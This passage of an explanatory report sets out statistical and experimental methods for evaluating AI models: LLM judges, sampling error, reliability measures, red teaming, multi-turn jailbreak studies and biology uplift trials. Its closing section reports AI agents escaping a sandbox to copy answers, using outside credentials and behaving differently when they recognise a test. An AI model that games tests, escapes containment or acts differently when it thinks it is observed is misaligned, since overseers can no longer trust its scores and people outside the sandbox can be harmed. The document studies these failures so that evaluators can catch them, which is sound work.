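| Specialists reject | 27 | 63 | 90 |
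| Total | 127 | 73 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the specialists on 163 of the 200 answers, or about 82%, but it accepts 63.5% of the sample where the specialists accept 55%, an overestimate of 8.5 points. The evaluators can subtract that from the judge's figure for all 2,000 answers and report about 55.5%. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a technique that the Network mentions for combining many machine grades with a few human ones. The evaluators should repeat the check for each model, since a judge that favours one model's style of writing would distort the comparison between them.

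Agreement alone can be misleading when most answers are wrong. If only 5% of the explanations were correct, a judge that rejected everything would agree with the specialists 95% of the time. It also helps to have two specialists grade the same answers. If they often disagree, the rubric probably needs rewriting before anyone concludes that the judge is at fault.

### Combining several attempts

When a model attempts each item several times, the evaluators have to decide what counts as solving it. For example, the model might answer 12, 15, 15, 12 and 15 to a question whose correct answer is 12.

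- **Mean accuracy** is the share of attempts that are correct, here 2 out of 5, or 0.4.
- **Pass@k** counts an item as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@5 here is 1.
- **Majority vote** takes the most common answer, here 15, and gives a score of 0.

If the wrong answers had been 15, 9 and 7, the majority vote would have been 12, for a score of 1, and the other two scores would not have changed. A model therefore scores higher under majority voting when its wrong answers differ from one another.

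Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is suitable for measuring how much a model could help a hacker, who can try again and will know when the code works. It would overstate the reliability of a medical chatbot, because a patient who gets five different answers cannot tell which is right. Evaluators should also report the number of attempts with the score, because more attempts raise it. A model that solves a task 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass@5 of 41% and a pass@12 of 72%.

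Princeton researchers argue that NIST gives too little weight to repeated attempts. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers want reliability to be a design principle in its own right. Suppose two agents both average 70% on 100 tasks. One solves the same 70 tasks every time, so its operator can learn which tasks not to give it. The other has a 70% chance of solving each task and may fail on any of them. Mean accuracy cannot distinguish the two agents, but over five attempts at each task, the first still solves only 70 tasks, while the second solves almost all 100 at least once.

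The researchers ran more than 500 tests on 14 leading models and found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They call the findings preliminary, and the study covers few benchmarks. But their case for repeated runs does not depend on the trend, and evaluators who already make several attempts per item can report the variation without running more tests.

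### Keeping logs and finding faults

The Network advises evaluators to start with small runs and fix any problems before running the full test. They should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and separate logs of what the judge did. Each log should include the model version, the provider, the settings, the exact version of the test code and a label for the purpose of the run, so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for a final result.

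Nobody can read every transcript of a large test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper from AISI and CAISI, suggests reading some in full and only the beginning and end of others. It also recommends picking out suspicious cases: runs that hit a token limit, successes after surprisingly few steps, and models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. A quick success may mean the model found an unintended shortcut or cheated.

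Language models can help read transcripts. CAISI has tested too many models to review every transcript by hand, so it gives AI reviewers a rubric of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, as NIST explains. These reviewers need the same checks as any LLM judge. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends starting with a general question, reading transcripts to narrow it down, and then testing the finished rubric against human review on logs that weren't used to write it, following the same logic as the three-way split.

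Many faults are simple, such as formatting errors, misread instructions and unnoticed refusals. The provider may also be serving a degraded version of the model. The Network recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating any large gap. If an outside evaluator gets 41% where the developer reported 70%, one likely explanation is a fault in the evaluator's set-up. Another is that the developer tuned its prompts on the test items behind its reported score.

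## What a test score can support

Suppose the company's model repairs 104 of the 130 exercises in its evaluation set, a score of 80%. Another 130 exercises of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score, because they might include a few more that the model cannot repair. Before anyone relies on the 80%, the evaluators need to work out how far it could be from the model's true success rate, and which exercises that rate applies to.

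### Sampling error

Sampling error is the part of a score that comes from the luck of the draw. Its usual measure is the standard error. For a share p of correct answers on n independent items, the formula is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 130, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain the true rate in about 95% of tests, so the evaluators can report 80% plus or minus 6.9 points. Halving the margin takes about four times as many exercises, so with 500 it would be 3.5 points.

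Comparisons between models are even less certain. If a rival model scored 74% on a separate set of 130 exercises, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points, so the 6-point gap could easily be luck. Giving both models the same exercises and comparing them item by item usually reduces this uncertainty, because a hard exercise lowers both scores. Luck can also decide whether a model passes a numerical threshold, such as those in China's rules, if its true rate is close to that threshold.

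The formula is misleading when a test finds no failures. Suppose the company sends its finished system 300 harmful requests and gets no harmful output. The observed failure rate is zero, so the standard error is also zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly. The evaluators can instead calculate how high the true rate could be before 300 clean results became surprising. If each request has a chance p of producing harm, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when p = 1%. The evaluators can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests a day would produce thousands of harmful answers daily.

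Even the 1% limit holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. In real use, an attacker who gets a refusal rewords the request instead of picking another at random, and one who finds a wording that works will use it again and may post it online. Test prompts can also be less varied than they look. If the 300 trials were 10 requests sent 30 times each, and the system always treated a given request the same way, the evaluators would have only 10 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 26%.

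### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

A test score can describe how accurately a model answers the exact questions in the test or all questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

Suppose the company's model always repairs the same 104 exercises and always fails on the other 26. The evaluators get 80% however often they repeat the test, so the model's benchmark accuracy has no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy still has a margin of 6.9 points, because a new set of 130 might contain 20 or 35 exercises that it cannot repair. If the model instead had an 80% chance of repairing any exercise on any attempt, five attempts at each would give 650 independent results and shrink both margins to about 3.1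 points.

Real models fall between these extremes. Let B be the variance in success rates between items, W the average variance between attempts at the same item, and K the number of attempts at each item. The two standard errors are then:

- benchmark accuracy: √(W / nK)
- generalized accuracy: √((B + W/K) / n)

More attempts reduce only the part that comes from W. Reducing the rest takes more items.

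With one attempt per item, the formula for generalized accuracy gives the same result as the simple one, since B + W = p(1 − p). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, accordingly describes the simple method as valid for generalized accuracy but says it overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. It adds that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

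Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a technique common in other fields, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Its simplest form builds on the Rasch model, which *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies to language models:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β

Here p is the chance that a model solves an item, θ is the model's ability and β is the item's difficulty. A model with ability 1 would solve an item of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and an item of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. A GLMM adds the assumption that difficulties vary randomly, usually along a bell curve. A computer then estimates abilities and difficulties together, using every model's answers to estimate how hard each item is. Generalized accuracy is a model's predicted success rate averaged over the whole distribution of difficulties.

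The NIST team tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The GLMM estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the plain averages, with narrower margins of error. The GLMM requires more assumptions, but evaluators can check some against the data.

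The analysis also revealed details that an average hides. In GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of models averaged roughly 83%. In the task with word problems about small tables, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. In the task that asked whether arguments were logically valid, answers to the same question varied more from one attempt to the next.

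Adding questions from the same benchmark does not remove every source of error, because the benchmark's peculiarities remain. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a larger statistical model of this type to 29,923 results from nine benchmarks, 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds. The statistical model includes terms for how well a particular AI model suits a particular benchmark or scaffold, and these can change the ranking even when the AI models' average abilities stay the same.

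### Reliability as a separate result

Variation between attempts, which statisticians treat as noise, matters a great deal to anyone who relies on an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 measures of reliability under four headings, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. It is the full study behind the Princeton comments on NIST's draft and now covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

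The researchers used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time.

| Heading | Example of a measure | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed | Low for all models; smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
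| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 | Most agents coped with failing tools, but many still stumbled over reworded instructions |
| Predictability | 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (0 or 1) | Newer models' confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA it did not separate successes from failures any better |
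| Safety | 1 minus the rate of rule violations times their average severity | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The two agents from the earlier example both average 70% on 100 tasks, but the consistency measure gives them different scores. The agent that always solves the same 70 tasks scores 1, while the agent with a 70% chance on every task scores 0.16 and would succeed on all five attempts at only about 17 tasks. Five attempts per task are too few to measure consistency well, because the results often agree by chance. The second agent's measured consistency would average about 0.33 instead of 0.16.

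The slight improvement in overall reliability since 2024 was mostly on τ-bench, with almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. Their evidence comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and 26 tasks is a small sample. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since the study. It is better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than of how reliable today's best agents are.

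The Princeton University comment asks for a separate reliability objective and points out that NIST's own risk management framework already treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthiness. It also asks evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, and to say whether a person will check the agent's work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but a poor choice to issue refunds unsupervised.

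That is a good argument for any system that will act alone. It applies less well to tests of misuse, because a criminal can try again after a failure, and a model that repaired attack code consistently would be more dangerous than an erratic one. NIST could accept the request and still let evaluators decide when to measure reliability.

### Contamination and blind tests

None of these calculations can detect contamination. Suppose a fifth of the exercises had appeared in the model's training data with their solutions, and the model had memorised them. If it could repair 60% of unfamiliar exercises, it would score 68%. Adding more leaked exercises would shrink the standard error without making the score more accurate. Evaluators can look for leaks by testing the model on new, similar items, as researchers did for GSM8K, or keep the test secret, as Scale AI did with DualChem.

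NIST is trying out secret test data on a larger scale in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), announced in July (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply a task and unpublished data, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. In its road map, NIST aims eventually to include hundreds of tasks and promises to publish measures of uncertainty with the scores (NIST, 2026). The programme began with three tests and results from one model.

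According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, AITE's three initial tasks all require a model to interpret images. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on checking variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public-safety emergencies. None tests for a dangerous ability, so AITE's value for safety evaluation so far lies in its method.

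NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting a model's results on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible once there are many datasets. The genome test shows why running more trials does not make the results generalise. With 10,000 independent trials, sampling error in an error rate is at most about one percentage point either way, but all the trials come from one dataset and one task.

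Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting faulty questions. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They compared results on the full and reduced sets and found that the faulty answer keys had made agents look overconfident, because tasks the agents had solved were marked wrong. An organisation that runs a blind test therefore has to pay for checking that the public would otherwise do for free.

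### Saturation and METR's longer tasks

A clean, well-maintained benchmark can still become saturated. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that scores of 0% are as useless for comparing models as scores of 100%, and that models now pass quickly through the range in between. On GPQA-Diamond, it recorded 35% for Claude 2, released in July 2023, and 87% for Grok 4, released two years later.

For a safety evaluator, saturation at the top is the more serious problem. If a model repairs all 130 pieces of attack code, the company knows that the model has at least that much skill, but not how much more. The company can no longer use the test as evidence that the model falls short of a dangerous level.

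METR had this problem with its time horizons, which it usually gives for a 50% success rate rather than AISI's 80%. In January 2026, it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This temporarily narrowed the margins for recent models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the model had nearly saturated the tasks.

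The choice of statistical curve also affects the result. METR fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success, and performance on very easy tasks strongly affects its slope. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and open-ended ones that are harder to mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded in November that the abilities models need for AI research and development were also becoming harder to measure. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The newest models, such as Opus 5.5,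 nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Ability is easiest to measure on tasks where a program can check the answer, and training has also improved models most on these tasks. A time horizon based on them may therefore overstate what a model can do in work that depends on judgement.

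Companies' internal records support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a similar success rate on tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The tasks, models and scoring all differ, so the ratio between these task lengths shouldn't be treated as a correction factor. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites company data of this kind as evidence that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about both current ability and future growth. The data support the claim about current ability better than the claim about growth, since OpenAI's completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

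### Precision about the wrong thing

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark gives a "sheen of rigor" to a story many people already believe. Witkin writes that the benchmark's tasks are contrived and that its human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. The same complaint could apply to GLMMs and standard errors in general, because better statistics might only make a poor test more persuasive.

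In the earlier example, a score of 95% on the 200-question security quiz has a margin of about 3 points. Using 5,000 questions would reduce the margin to 0.6 points, but the company still would not know whether the model could repair attack code. Generalized accuracy would not help, because it extends the result only to similar questions. Readers may forget that a narrow margin does not account for poor construct validity, contamination or differences between the test and real use.

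But careful statistics often weaken a claim. The range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to discourage anyone from basing an argument on the figure of 12 hours. Estimating how difficult each item is can expose faulty questions or labels, which helps show whether the test measures what its designers intended. Leaving out the margins of error would not fix a flawed test, and it would give the evaluator less reason to doubt the result. METR has also addressed part of Witkin's criticism by adding open-ended tasks, though the results of these tasks are harder to summarise in a number.

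The objection is most useful as advice about how to spend money on testing. Once sampling error is small compared with the doubt about what a test measures, additional money should go to a different kind of evidence rather than more items. The company could, for example, watch novices try to use the model against a defended network. NIST applies similar reasoning in its ARIA programme, which combines model tests with red teaming and field tests. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe how well such complex systems perform.

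## Red teaming and studies with human users

The company's model repaired 80% of the faulty attack code when tested without filters. The finished product has filters, which some users will try to bypass, and the company can use red teamers to test them. To find out whether the product would help an unskilled criminal, the company needs an uplift study with unskilled participants.

### Setting up a red-team exercise

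The company first decides which harms the testers should look for, in which version of the product, and what counts as a failure. "Unsafe answers" is too vague to grade. A better definition of failure would be supplying working attack code to someone with no permission to test the server.

The company then picks the testers. Someone who is good at persuading chatbots to comply after a refusal may not know whether the resulting code works. A security specialist will know but may give up after the first refusal, so the company probably needs both.

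The testers' access affects what they can find. Through the public product, they see what a criminal would see. If they can also switch the filters off, they can tell whether the model itself refuses harmful requests or only the filters block them. According to *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI asks developers for a way to switch off the filters, the means to fine-tune the model and enough testing time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also concludes that red teaming works better when government testers have deeper access.

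If a red team finds no failures in two days, it has shown only that the product can withstand two days of attempts by that team, and a criminal may have weeks. The company should therefore record the hours spent and the number of conversations as well as the failures.

Graders then rank each failure by severity. They might ask how much damage the answer could do, how much of it is already on the web, and how easily someone else could get the model to produce it again. Working attack code that anyone could get from the model is much worse than a vague paragraph that took an expert three days to extract.

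After developers fix a failure, testers need to repeat the original conversation and try variations of it, preferably with some new testers, because the fix may block only that conversation. They should also send harmless requests, because a fix that blocks every question about web servers would make the product useless to people who defend those servers.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

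Suppose the red team holds 400 conversations and 12 of them end in failures, each of a different kind. This 3% rate does not predict how often customers' conversations would go wrong. The testers were trying to cause failures, and ordinary customers would probably encounter them far less often, but a criminal who learned how to cause one of the 12 might succeed nearly every time. The count also depends on the testers' effort and skill, so if the next exercise finds only four failures, the product may be safer, or the testers may have been less skilled or made less effort.

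To estimate a rate, the company would need a random sample of the conversations it cares about, such as last month's. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using fixed tests alongside observations of models in real use and attacks by AI agents, because each method is suited to a different question.

Two red teams working separately can roughly estimate how many failures remain undiscovered. Suppose one finds 12 failures, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's failures, which suggests that it finds about half of all failures. The standard estimate of the total is therefore 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate will be too low if some failures are much harder to find than others, which is likely.

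Automation further weakens the link between the number of failures found and the risk. An automated system can keep searching for as long as its owner pays for the computing, so the number of failures it finds partly reflects the budget. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past its safeguards. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all the bounty participants combined at finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run on its biological weapons filters from April to September.

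### Refusal rates and single messages

Most safety benchmarks test a model's response to a single message, though red teamers rarely stop at one. In *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic warns against relying on single-message tests and against judging a model by how often it refuses. Its recommendations come from the company's own experience rather than a new experiment. Anthropic uses "safety evaluation" narrowly, to mean tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm.

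Anthropic wants evaluators to measure needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would leave a person in crisis without support. In cybersecurity, a good model should explain how to protect a server while withholding instructions for attacking one.

Evaluating single messages can miss a harmful purpose that a user reveals gradually. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can show that the user means to target vulnerable people.

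Anthropic addresses this by having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. The grader then reads the whole conversation and fails the model if any reply was inappropriate. Psychologists, biologists or other specialists help decide which situations are realistic and what counts as a good reply. In separate guidance, Anthropic warns that simulated users are imperfect and recommends checking them against real usage where possible.

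Many of the other recommendations resemble NIST's and the International Network's. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic's priorities are to define what a test should measure before running it, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty. An LLM grader might, for instance, pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though harmful information follows.

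Failing a conversation for one bad reply makes sense if one bad reply is enough to cause harm, but longer conversations are then more likely to fail. A model with a 99% chance of handling each message well, independently of the others, would pass about 90% of ten-message conversations and 82% of twenty-message ones. Evaluators who use this rule should report how long the conversations were.

Older figures from Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* show how much a single-message test can hide. They give the share of appropriate responses in tests about suicide and self-harm:

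| Model | Single message, clear risk | Longer conversation | Taking over an older conversation partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 score 1.4 points apart on single messages, and a buyer might reasonably treat them as equals. In longer conversations, the gap is 30 points. The longer tests also check more behaviors, such as whether the model asks clarifying questions, so length alone may not explain the whole drop in scores.

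The technology company Cisco found a similar problem across developers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks in longer conversations. The success rate of attacks rose from under 3% to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, when the attacker could continue after a refusal. But attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded 34% of the time with single prompts and only 8% in longer conversations, the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models. Evaluators therefore cannot convert a single-prompt score into a multi-turn score, or the reverse, by adding a penalty.

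Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, from 88%. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, and its success rates depend on the attacks it chose. The change in the models' ranking is more credible than any single rate.

Longer tests can also give reassuring results. Mai, Gausen and colleagues, in *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, worked with police and policy experts to simulate romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive. AISI concluded that the text models tested gave fraudsters "limited operational uplift", though open-weight models without safeguards helped noticeably more. The tests did not cover fake voices, images or video, and they assessed the models' responses rather than what people managed to do with them.

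### How an uplift study works

An uplift study is an experiment on people, and its design comes largely from medicine. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the non-profit research organisation RAND, covers both uplift studies and benchmarks for general-purpose AI (GPAI). It groups its suggestions into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. The suggestions are meant to make results reproducible and to strengthen external validity and internal validity (whether the model caused the difference between the groups).

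*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift study in a physical biology laboratory. It tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work that resembles the steps of making a virus. The trial shows what each step of an uplift study is for.

The researchers publicly registered their main outcome, completing three core tasks out of five, before the participants started. Researchers who choose the outcome afterwards can pick whichever of many comparisons happens to look impressive.

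The team recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience through advertisements around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology-related subjects. They may have been better prepared than many would-be attackers, but perhaps less determined.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and 76 to work without them. If participants had chosen their group, the most motivated might have picked the models and done better because of their motivation. With random assignment, the groups differ in such ways only by chance.

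The 76 participants in the control group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but network filters blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the difference between the groups measures what access to the models adds to access to the web. The models ran without their safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests). Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment.

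Two coordinators collected and mixed the samples from both groups, so the graders did not know whose work they were assessing. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have affected how hard they tried.

### What the laboratory trial found

The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each, without instruction from staff. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models more than doubling it.

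The language models may have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the web group. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose only after the trial, and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is likely but not certain.

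Records of what participants did help explain why they did not finish the work despite the models' strong benchmark scores. The models often gave wrong details for one of the core tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Two fifths of the group with access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

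The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make these models, was one of the study's two funders. The funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and the public registration and blinded grading would have made it hard to bias the result.

### How many people a trial needs

The trial turned out to be too small. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference (its statistical power). Only about 6% of all participants completed the tasks, and detecting a difference when success is that rare requires far larger groups.

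For success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. To detect a rise in success from 5% to 10%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

That is about 860 people, who on the same schedule would spend about 134,000 hours in the laboratory, compared with about 24,000 for the actual trial if everyone had attended every session. A model that doubled the number of people able to make a dangerous virus would be a serious matter, but Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. "No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the models were harmless.

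Even with an easier outcome, detecting a difference as large as the one in cell culture would take about 200 people per group. Tracking progress step by step gets more information from each person, but 21 steps out of 22 is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study and argues that seeking statistical power makes no sense in this field. It recommends taking many measurements along the way and recording how people use the system. In the pilot, for example, the option to upload pictures went unused, which suggests that training users better might raise the risk without any change to the model. But a company deciding whether a model helps novices at all still needs statistical evidence, because a handful of people may do well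 by luck.

### Outdated models and faster tests

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only partway through. Developers have since released several generations of models. Critics can fairly question the usefulness of a trial whose models are out of date by the time its results are published.

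How long a trial's findings stay useful depends on the result. If an old model clearly helped novices, a stronger one probably would too. A finding of little or no help becomes outdated much sooner. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Their evidence that models can score highly on benchmarks yet give little practical help will stay useful for longer. So will the low success rate they found with the web alone, which anyone planning another trial needs to know.

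Some of the delay is avoidable. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on uplift studies and described emerging remedies, including shared libraries of standard tasks and versioned test set-ups. A team could then repeat a trial with a new model without redesigning everything, though the trial would still need hundreds of participants and several weeks.

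Developers therefore rely heavily on quicker tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's published biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These question sets are inexpensive to run and their results are easy to compare, but they don't involve novices or laboratory work.

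Computer-based uplift studies test novices but leave out laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had only the web on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. The effect is far larger than the 1.42 found in the laboratory. The tasks and measures differ, so the gap is not an exact measure of the effect of leaving out laboratory work, but it fits the idea that novices get stuck on manual work. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a benchmark score may overstate what a novice can do with a model today and better indicate what a skilled user could do.

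Exercises with experts are another way to test a new model quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Two scientific scenarios each had 16 participants, who were given 16 hours to finish. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have done the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. None of the participants' reports scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

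This evidence is much more current than the laboratory trial, but its figures for time saved are opinions and estimates, not comparisons with people who worked without the model. Over the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, the web group became more confident that a language model would have helped them, while the group that had a model became less confident that it helped.

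## When models recognise, cheat or escape a test

So far the company's evaluators have assumed that the model attempts the exercises as intended and stays inside the sandbox. But the model might detect that a practice server is fake and act differently than it would on a real one. It might pass an exercise without repairing any code, for instance by finding a stored solution. It might also leave the sandbox and attack someone else's computer.

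If a model recognises a test, it may behave differently than it would in real use. If it cheats, its score is wrong, and if it escapes the test environment, it can harm people outside. These problems can occur together. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox to look for answers they could copy.

### Models that detect the test

Needham and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by having models judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Schoen and colleagues showed in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Models took fewer covert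 actions when their reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends.

That result suggests that tests make models look too safe, but OpenAI has since reported a test that made them look less safe than they were in use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a test of respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar situations, taken from anonymised logs of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

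The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. The purpose they inferred seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they inferred the right purpose, but in only 22.8% of those where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

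Models now very often recognise some tests. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's assessment rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

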